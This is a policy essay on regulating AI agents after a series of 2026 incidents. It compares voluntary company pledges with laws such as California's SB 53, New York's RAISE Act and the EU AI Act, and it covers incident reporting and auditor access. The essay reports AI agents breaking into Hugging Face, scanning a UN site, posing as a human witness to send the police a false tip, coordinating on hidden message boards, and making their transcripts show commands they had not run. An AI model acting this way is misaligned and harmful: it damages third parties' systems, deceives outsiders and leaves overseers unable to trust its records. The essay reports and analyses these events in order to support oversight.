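Google and Meta have promised to hire auditors but have not joined the Paris promise on shutdown. Microsoft has done the reverse. Voluntary measures let each company choose which commitments to accept, which is a weakness even when everyone who signs is sincere.

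### What companies have done without a law

The best evidence for voluntary action is how companies behaved after the break-ins. OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' messages and promised stricter alignment requirements and more isolated test environments. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, then switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also paused training in late July and built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit a test, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Meta, which had also disclosed an incident, said it would investigate and publish more.

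OpenAI has held back models as well. The day before the White House signing, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then told CNBC that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". He spoke during a pause that OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

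Pauses like these are expensive for a company in a race, and they are hard to dismiss as publicity. They were also fast. Anthropic stopped training within about ten days of OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is less time than a legislature usually needs to draft a bill. Johnson said in September that technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. The accord is also quicker than most statutes, with a deadline for appointing auditors 93 days after the signing.

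Companies also have technical expertise and knowledge of what is happening inside their models that governments lack, according to Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who leads the AI and cyber security practice at Marks & Clerk. She described this to the International Bar Association as an imbalance of power, but it is also a reason to doubt that a regulator could have designed Anthropic's monitoring tool.

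Law is not always more durable than a voluntary commitment. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled most of President Biden's AI measures, including attempts to establish stronger safeguards.

Still, the company took every one of these precautions after an intrusion. It also decided how long its pause would last, what to publish and whether it had fixed the problem. And a pause at one developer leaves its competitors free to carry on. The heads of the leading companies seem to see this difficulty. In September Altman said that OpenAI would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers, and Amodei said that development needed to slow down. They would have less reason to want rules for everyone if each company could safely restrain itself.

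A legislature could keep much of the speed of voluntary measures by requiring each company to write its own safety plan and penalising it for breaking the plan. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes roughly this approach with the largest developers. The company can change its methods as the technology changes, but it can't ignore its published plan, even briefly, because a rival is about to release a new system. A company that expects penalties will probably promise less, so the law also needs to set a minimum that every plan must meet.

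### From national to international rules

None of this yet shows that the rules must be international. Since most of the leading agents come from American companies, a single American statute could protect a hotel in Kyoto about as well as one in Texas, if it covered harm abroad and gave foreign victims a way to complain.

Congress shows little sign of passing a federal statute. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Johnson described consensus as "elusive". American states have been more active, but Duball reports that they have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions. The premise about national authorities therefore rests mainly on the United States' unwillingness to legislate. This is a problem for supporters of a treaty, because a government that will not pass a statute is also unlikely to ratify a treaty requiring one.

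Competition between countries is a more lasting reason for common rules. A government that imposes costly duties on its own developers may worry that they will lose ground to foreign ones. On the day of the accord, Trump described AI as a race with China in which there would be no "second place". The two countries had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for AI incidents, but he was not keen to go much further. He said the United States was ahead and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" A common rule would reduce the fear of losing ground, but only if each country could check that the other was following it.

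Foreign regulators may also have to rely on the goodwill of a developer's home government. Until 11 October, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models for safety testing, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. The British testers needed consent from both the company and the US government, and had no legal right to either. An agreement between the two governments could have protected the testers' access even if no other country had joined.

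The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) acknowledges that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. This supports cooperation in general but doesn't show that every duty needs a treaty. A country can regulate a booking agent used by its own residents on its own, but it will struggle to stop a test in another country from reaching its hospitals or banks. The case for international rules is strongest for tests and other activities that a developer carries out at home but that can damage systems abroad.

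### Objections to binding rules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI. His argument has considerable merit, since badly set-up tests gave both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents the opportunity to act as they did.

The argument against voluntary measures does not depend on existential risk. Governments regulate aircraft, lifts and electrical wiring because failures hurt people who had no part in the engineering. If LeCun is right about the causes, legislators should probably concentrate on containment and ordinary security, and they have less reason to create a special body for superintelligent machines. That would be an argument against some of the more ambitious proposals, but not against a duty to keep tests away from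 other people's computers.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act is binding law, enforced with fines, so she is defending regulation. She disagrees with people who think Europe needs rules beyond its own.

The Act does reach foreign companies that sell in the EU, and it includes duties to report serious incidents. However, it excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether an accidental break-in during a supposedly closed test falls within that exception. The Act also helps the hotel in Kyoto only to the extent that companies apply their European precautions everywhere. Three EU members, France, Finland and the Netherlands, signed the Paris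 Call a month after Virkkunen's remark, which suggests that their governments saw some value in coordination beyond the Act.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects to the motives of companies that ask for rules. In November Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice the cost of a $5 million audit, but a start-up may have to close.

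Legislators can address much of this by drafting the law carefully. Expensive duties such as audits can apply only above a certain size or level of capability, and complying with a short list of prohibitions costs a small, careful company very little. Voluntary measures have the same problem. Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the accord's principles themselves, and they will also hire the auditors who check whether they follow those principles. Sacks has given a good reason not to let the industry write its own rules, and it applies at least as strongly to the accord.

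The hardest objection to answer is that early rules may lock in the wrong practice. A law from 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots write and paid little attention to the tools and permissions that make an agent dangerous. A law passed in anger in August 2026 might have disconnected every capable model from the internet, ending the live tests that show how an agent treats a stranger's website. Companies would then have spent money complying with a requirement that was no longer useful, while regulators measured the wrong thing.

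The usual remedy is to state the required result in the statute and the method in a technical standard that experts can revise. The statute would forbid an agent under test from entering a system without its owner's permission. The standard would describe how to prevent this, and the regulator could update it every year. This gives companies less certainty, because they may follow the standard and still face a claim if their agent enters a system without permission. Keeping the standard current would also require a capable regulator.

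Prohibitions on conduct have aged fairly well. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in are relying on a 1987 California law against unauthorised computer access.

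## A duty to report incidents

A ban on entering other people's computer systems does little good if nobody finds out when an agent breaks it. Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its own systems, but the Philadelphia police did not learn that Claude had sent them a false tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. UNCTAD heard from OpenAI that a model had targeted its statistics site. Melissa Fleming, a UN undersecretary-general, said the organisation "is also the victim of a rogue AI model", according to Arete News.

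The European Union and California already require AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But in most cases these laws apply only after serious harm. None of them would have required a report about the police tip, and the EU rules would have required one about the UN site only on a strained reading.

### The parts of a reporting duty

When an agent makes 400 false reservations at a hotel in Kyoto, the hotel sees the bookings but can't tell whose agent made them. The deployer can find the account and the instruction. The developer may be the only one who notices the same fault in agents at twenty other companies, but it may not have the deployer's logs. A reporting duty should therefore bind both the deployer and the developer, but one joint report should be enough.

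Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and then the authorities. The provider must also report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A hotel chain that deploys an agent on another company's model has no duty to report under either state law.

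*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review only the reports from developers. The office "may" review the others.

The trigger is the part that most affects whether a report ever arrives. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

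- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
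- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of the four definitions can be met without any injury or loss, and it requires the model to deceive its own developer, so an agent that lies to a police force doesn't meet it. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four definitions. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the threshold is so high that California said the Hugging Face attack did not reach it.

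Both states require very little information. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to identify the victim or the cause. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argued in a panel press release that safeguards must cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". Incident reports should cover both too. A report on the July attack that described only the model would have left out the impossible tasks and the open channel between agents, the two faults OpenAI could most easily fix.

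The affected third party should be notified at the same time as the regulator and given enough detail, such as times and internet addresses, to search its own logs. Neither state law requires this. The two offices can pass reports to other parts of government, and a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the Philadelphia police would have had no right to be told about a false tip.

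Finally, a company must face a penalty for failing to report. Both states cap the penalty for a first failure at $1 million and impose it only on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Smaller frontier developers also have a duty to report, but it hardly binds them because neither act fines them for ignoring it.

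A penalty also works only if someone discovers the failure to report, and the company's staff are best placed to do so. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a false police tip while checking a web-research test might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. New York's final text omits whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

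### What the current laws require

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Provider, alerted by the deployer | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
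| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four critical safety incidents | The same four |
| Clock starts | When the provider or deployer becomes aware | Under the Code, when the provider learns that its model was involved | At discovery | At a determination or a reasonable belief |
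| Time limit | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

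The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to the two dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, the reporting duty applies to little. Even afterwards, it will not cover most of the agents that people use every day, including those that book hotels, because the high-risk list is for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

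The duty for general-purpose models is already in force, but only for models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act sets no number of days for reporting, so the deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. It allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must still report incidents but has not committed to the Code's deadlines.

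In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set a lower threshold for reporting by covering events that increased the risk of a disaster without causing one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and on 29 September 2025 he signed the narrower SB 53. Pho reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers that a mistake. OpenAI also wants a stronger law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported its request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, a month after the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

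SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident. It could therefore change which companies the law covers but leave in place the threshold that excluded the year's best-known break-in.

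New York's original bill had a wider trigger for reporting, which could include events that had not yet harmed anyone, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature, but it is unclear whether it can also redefine an incident.

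Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that California should ensure developers report enough about serious incidents, partly because its choices influence other states. If other legislatures copy the text of SB 53, they will also copy the conditions that trigger a report.

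### A clock that starts at discovery

Under a rule like California's, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In a hypothetical case, three developers' agents each break into a stranger's database on 1 March. The first developer reviews its logs daily, finds the intrusion on 2 March and must report it by 17 March. The second checks its logs once a year, finds the intrusion on 1 December and also complies if it reports by 16 December. The third never checks, so it never has anything to report. The first developer pays for the most monitoring and gets the bad publicity nine months before the second.

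New York's reporting deadline is somewhat better. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay reporting for weeks while it debates whether to call an alert an incident. In the July attack, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on the 19th, and the company found evidence of its agents' role on the 20th. If the attack had qualified and New York's rule had been in force, the report would have been due on 22 or 23 July, depending on how much the company learned from the alert. California's deadline would have been 4 August. Neither law's reporting period would have started on 11 July, when the attack began, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it.

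A legislature could count the reporting deadline from when the developer *should* have discovered the incident. This is fair in principle, but the parties would argue for months about what a reasonable company would have noticed, and by then the report would be of little use to the victim. The standard works better for deciding on a penalty afterwards.

A fixed duty to search is more practical. The law could, for example, require developers to review the logs of any agent that can reach outside systems, finish within 30 days of each run, and report any incident within 72 hours of finding it. Most of the search can be automated. Anthropic used software to scan about 481 million transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, so a large developer can handle the volume. But Anthropic's first, smaller search missed an intrusion, so the law should require the search to be competent but not perfect.

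Complaints from outside should also trigger a deadline. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. A rule might give a company 72 hours to check its logs after a third party sends it the times and addresses of suspicious activity. The third party needs a contact to send this information to. New York will require large developers to register three named contacts for questions from officials, but the law keeps those details off the public list.

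Every report should also state when the incident occurred and when the developer found it. A regulator could then see which developers habitually discover incidents late, and could raise the penalty or ask to inspect their monitoring.

### The police tip and the UN scans under each law

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia tip on 18 July, while Anthropic was testing it. The spam filter stopped the message, and no one was killed or injured. Claude deceived the police, not Anthropic, so none of California's four definitions of an incident fits. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the computing threshold for a frontier model. New York's law was not yet in force, but it would have led to the same result.

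The test would not have counted as a reportable incident under the EU's high-risk rules, even if they had already applied. Claude was not working as a high-risk system, and providers report to the member state where the incident happened, so no member state would receive a report of an incident in Pennsylvania. The wording of the duty for general-purpose models has no such geographical limit, but a message in a spam folder is not one of the listed harms, and filling in a public form is not a cybersecurity breach.

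OpenAI's agents scanned the UNCTAD site from 13 April to 19 June. UNCTAD reported no loss of confidential data and no disruption, so the scans fall far short of the American thresholds. Whether European rules required a report is less certain. The researcher who traced the scans thinks some agents got past the site's restrictions, and the Code of Practice includes cyberattacks among serious breaches. If the scans were a serious breach, OpenAI had to report them to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. Had it known on 19 June, the deadline would have been 24 June. But it is hard to call a breach serious when UNCTAD says no confidential data was lost, and OpenAI could also argue that the agents ran on a model it had not yet put on the market.

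The European Commission's guidelines weaken that last argument. They count the main training run as the start of a model's life cycle, so a developer that later sells the model in the EU can have duties before release. No court has decided how far these duties cover an accident during a test.

| Rule | Police tip, 18 July | UN scans, 13 April to 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report |
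| New York RAISE Act, if it had been in force | No report | No report |
| EU, high-risk systems, if they had applied | No report | No report |
| EU, general-purpose models | No report | Probably none; otherwise to the AI Office, five days after OpenAI learned of its model's role |
| 30-day search, then 72 hours | To the regulator and the police by 20 August | To the regulator and UNCTAD by 16 May, if the first scans got past a restriction |

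The last row applies the search duty described above, triggered by the acts on the list of forbidden acts proposed earlier. Claude posed as a human witness, which is on that list, so Anthropic would have had until 17 August to find the tip and three more days to report it. The police would have heard at least 48 days earlier than they did.

The UN case shows a larger potential benefit from prompt reporting. The activity lasted 68 days, and 16 May was the 34th, so an early report might have stopped half of the scans. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported the connection only 100 days after the last scan.

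The Hugging Face attack was probably reportable in Europe, since it was plainly a serious cyberattack and a small part of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July, so its deadline to report under the Code was 25 July. It made a public statement on 21 July. The attack was below the reporting threshold in OpenAI's home state, so whether a company must report an incident can depend on one definition.

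### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

After a crash in December 1974, aviation regulators learned the value of reporting near misses. A TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

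The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it about 100,000 accounts of errors and close calls a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry, but NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the body that could suspend their licences. NASA staff remove the names before sharing a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and involved neither a crime nor an accident.

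AI agents have near misses too. One of Anthropic's models noticed that it was in a cloud account unrelated to its exercise and stopped. No one was harmed in that part of the run, but other developers could learn from a report on it which warning signs a model notices and which it ignores. OpenAI's agents were using message boards during training in May, two months before some of them attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed this and been required to report it as a near miss, somebody might have closed the channel.

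The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot reports a personal error, and the waiver protects the pilot from punishment. An agent can't file a report in the relevant sense, so engineers must do it, and the party that fears punishment is usually their employer. Giving a company the same immunity as a pilot would be too generous, especially if the company saved money by leaving a test network open. Pilots also have a strong reason to want safer flights because they are on board, whereas the developer of a shopping agent doesn't bear the loss when the agent causes a hotel to lose bookings.

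Incident reports are also harder to anonymize than in aviation, because there are tens of thousands of commercial pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who follows the news would recognize OpenAI in an anonymous account of a thousand agents attacking a model repository.

Cybersecurity law is a closer match in some respects, since the reporting party is usually a company. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers essential services such as energy and hospitals, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Reporting in stages suits agent incidents well. On the first day, OpenAI could have reported that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, but it could not have explained why. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its first report but does not require it to, so a company could send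 a four-line report on day 15 and nothing more.

Cybersecurity reporting normally falls on the organisation that suffers the breach. If an agent steals customers' data from a hotel in Portugal, the hotel must notify the authority within 72 hours under the EU's data-protection law, though it may not know who did it. The agent's developer knows more but may have nothing to report under that law. A duty to report AI agent incidents would fill this gap by requiring the side that caused the intrusion to report it.

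### What could go wrong with a reporting duty

A reporting duty could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. A large agent service could generate thousands of minor workarounds a day, more than any office could read. Even a monitor without compulsory filings collects some trivial reports. *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, describes an outage that was assessed there as causing no harm under the monitor's own framework.

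The rules should sort events in advance, requiring an individual report whenever an agent enters an outside system, deceives an outsider or ignores an order to stop, and only a quarterly count of minor workarounds inside the deployer's own systems. With that count, the company should also state how many tasks its agents performed, a denominator that Shaffer Shane and colleagues lacked when they counted complaints on X. NASA's experience with pilots' reports suggests that a large volume is manageable when trained staff screen them. California's law, by contrast, is likely to produce very few reports, since it is narrow enough to exclude the Hugging Face attack.

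Reports can also reveal security weaknesses. A description of how agents got from a test network into a company's servers could help others repeat the intrusion, and an office that collects such descriptions becomes an attractive target itself. Security researchers handle this by telling the software's maker first and publishing later, often after 90 days. Incident reports could follow the same practice, with the regulator and the victim getting the technical details immediately and the public getting them after the victim had repaired the weakness or the 90 days had passed.

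The objection about self-incrimination is harder to dismiss. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued it on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that admitting an intrusion leads to a lawsuit, which could cost more than the maximum fine of $1 million for staying silent.

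Companies have less legal protection against self-incrimination than people do. In the United States the constitutional right does not extend to corporations, and in the EU regulators can demand facts from a company but can't force it to admit an infringement. A reporting duty would therefore probably be lawful. Companies might not comply with it, but some legal protection for their reports would help. The 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps the report out of evidence in court. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a prosecutor who obtains the company's logs by other means can still use them.

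A sensible compromise for AI agents would make an incident report inadmissible against the company that filed it on time, and prompt reporting would reduce any fine. The victim could still sue, using the report to learn whom to sue and the logs to prove the case. Individual employees should get stronger protection than the company, because they gain little from an unsafe shortcut and are often the first to see its results. These protections should not cover a company that hid an incident or reported it falsely.

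Bonta's lawsuit is also weaker evidence than it first appears that companies are better off staying silent about incidents. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own role. Any company that stays silent runs the risk that its victim will investigate.

The last serious worry is that companies would have to report the same incident to many agencies. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such incidents. The company also promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, after failing to report a breakout in the spring that led to the hacking of a German wiki. If each agency required a different form by a different deadline, engineers could spend the first days of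 an emergency on paperwork. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Wiley describes the state's 72-hour reporting limit as another standard at odds with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law.

For now the burden is small. California and New York require the same four items, so a developer that meets New York's deadline can send the same report to California. Both states can also accept a federal report if they judge the federal rules at least roughly equivalent. New York then requires the developer to send it a copy of the federal report at the same time, which keeps the state informed and adds almost no work.

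The best starting point for international reporting is *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in February 2025. It sets out 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The items include what happened, who suffered harm and how badly, the industry involved, and what the AI system was doing. The OECD separately defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, a definition that can include near misses.

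The framework is a voluntary reporting form with no deadlines or penalties. It covers all AI, so a version for agents would need extra items on the tools and permissions involved, whether anyone had ordered the agent to stop, and whether the affected system's operator had agreed to take part. Governments could adopt the form while keeping their own reporting thresholds and deadlines. A developer would then write one report and send it to each authority whose threshold the incident met, or to its home regulator for forwarding.

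### A confidential or a public registry

The October letter calls for containment failures to become public "eventually". California and New York, however, exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and each state's office will publish only an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. California's summaries start on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. California's first summary may not include the Hugging Face attack, because the state decided that the attack was below its threshold.

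Confidential registries encourage candour, because a developer is more likely to admit that a contractor left a test connected to the internet if competitors and journalists will not read about it. Confidentiality also protects victims, some of whom do not want it known that an agent got into their systems. Anthropic withheld several organisations' names partly because those organisations asked it to.

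A summary such as "four incidents involving unauthorised access" would not help a hotel work out whether its booking system has the same weakness. It also would not let outside researchers check whether the regulator had classified events correctly or missed a pattern. If the details stay secret, that work falls to a state office that may have few specialists. And if only the regulator knows which developers have poor records, customers can't avoid those developers.

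Aviation uses both anonymous and named reports. In the United States, NASA runs a system that publishes close calls without names, while accident investigators issue detailed public reports that identify the airline. The dividing line is roughly whether the event did serious damage. For AI agents, it should be whether the event reached a third party. A published report of a near miss inside a developer's own network could omit the company's name, even if readers sometimes guess it. A report of an intrusion into someone else's system should be published within 90 days and name the developer, but it should name the victim only if the victim agrees.

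A useful public entry would give the dates of the event and its discovery, the kind of act, the agent's tools and permissions, the cause as far as it is known, and the fix. It would not need to include the commands the agent used. Regulators and other developers' security teams could see those earlier, under a duty of confidence, because they are best able to check for the same fault.

An international body could run such a registry without the power to punish anyone, and companies might trust it more for that reason, as pilots trust NASA more than the FAA. National regulators would receive the compulsory reports, impose any penalties and forward the entries. The registry would still contain only what developers had found and chosen to describe accurately, unless outsiders could examine their logs.

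## Access for auditors and investigators

An outsider can usually read an AI developer's logs only if the developer agrees. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, but only once somebody has sued or opened a case. The EU's powers cover only some models. The most detailed outside examinations of 2026 took place at the companies' invitation. The companies were fairly open with the examiners but decided what they could examine and publish.

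### Before release, during use and after an incident

Before a release, an auditor tests how a product is likely to behave. For a booking agent, the auditor might build a copy of a hotel's website that is slow to confirm bookings, then watch whether the agent books the same room repeatedly. The result can be out of date within weeks, because the developer may update the model or the deployer may add tools.

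Continuing inspection examines a company's precautions more than any one product. Inspectors return regularly, or stay on site, to check that test networks are sealed and that someone responds to monitoring alerts. Anthropic has begun to allow something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the research organisation that also examined the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has also tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

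METR wants companies to log misconduct systematically and independent researchers to investigate what caused each of the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A rule that required audits only before release would have missed the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the hacking was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An inspector on site might have noticed the agents' message boards in May, two months before the attack.

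### What each level of access can show

The simplest form of access is querying, which means giving a model instructions and watching what it does. This lets an examiner find out whether an agent can perform an act and roughly how often it does so in a given set-up, but not what the agent did in a particular past incident.

Querying is also a poor way to find rare misconduct. Anthropic's first search of its records found that Claude had broken into real systems in about one in 47,000 test runs. An auditor who repeated 1,000 of those test runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an intrusion, and would have needed about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. If the auditor had properly sealed the tests off from real systems, no intrusions would have occurred.

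Activity logs are better evidence of what happened. A complete log can show whether an agent made the 400 false reservations, on whose account, and whether anyone told it to stop. The agent's written reasoning can help examiners tell a mistake from a deliberate workaround, though it is less reliable than the record of commands. But an examiner who receives only some of the logs can't conclude that nothing else happened, and no log shows why training produced an agent that behaves this way.

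That requires access to the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, and its training records. With these, a specialist can rerun an incident with one detail changed, look for signs that the model had registered its target as real, and check whether training rewarded similar shortcuts. The results are the best available evidence on whether other agents running on the same model will do the same thing, but they are still far from conclusive, as Anthropic found when it tried to establish what its own models had registered about their targets.

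Access to staff and infrastructure provides the best evidence about the company. Engineers' emails may show that someone had warned about an open connection, and an examiner who can search the servers directly doesn't have to rely on the company to pick the right files. Interviews are weaker evidence, since employees forget things and may have spoken to a lawyer first. If the logs are gone, access to staff and infrastructure does little to show what an agent did.

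An examiner sometimes needs only part of this. A hotel seeking compensation mainly needs the logs. A regulator setting a penalty also needs the emails, which show how careful the company was. Internals and training records matter most when the regulator is deciding whether to make the developer retrain the model.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the July attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They agreed terms on 29 July. METR lists seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the hacking benchmark's role. OpenAI added the last question. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000 in six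 days.

| Level of access | What OpenAI supplied | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly as a tool for analysis | How the research prototype, which made up about 95% of the agents, would act in other circumstances |
| Logs and written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Events after 13 July, and some activity that was lost or took place elsewhere |
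| Internals and training records | Some background on the prototype's training, which OpenAI redacted from the published report | How training led to the behaviour |
| Staff and infrastructure | Conversations with nine researchers, but no direct access to data systems | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes were adequate |

The investigators could not query the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the experiments that would best have tested why the agents behaved as they did. On matters outside METR's scope, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account and on advisers it engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

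The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, but the full copy of the message board arrived late on the final day. In their first draft they said they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators discovered this gap only because they could compare the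 transcripts with the messages on the board.

OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one.

The larger set changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had made transcripts show commands they had not run. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, though an earlier search for deception had missed it. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a name that appeared all over the board, usually referred to a single agent, which had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended on 31 July, as planned, it would probably have missed the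 tampering and underestimated how well organised the agents were.

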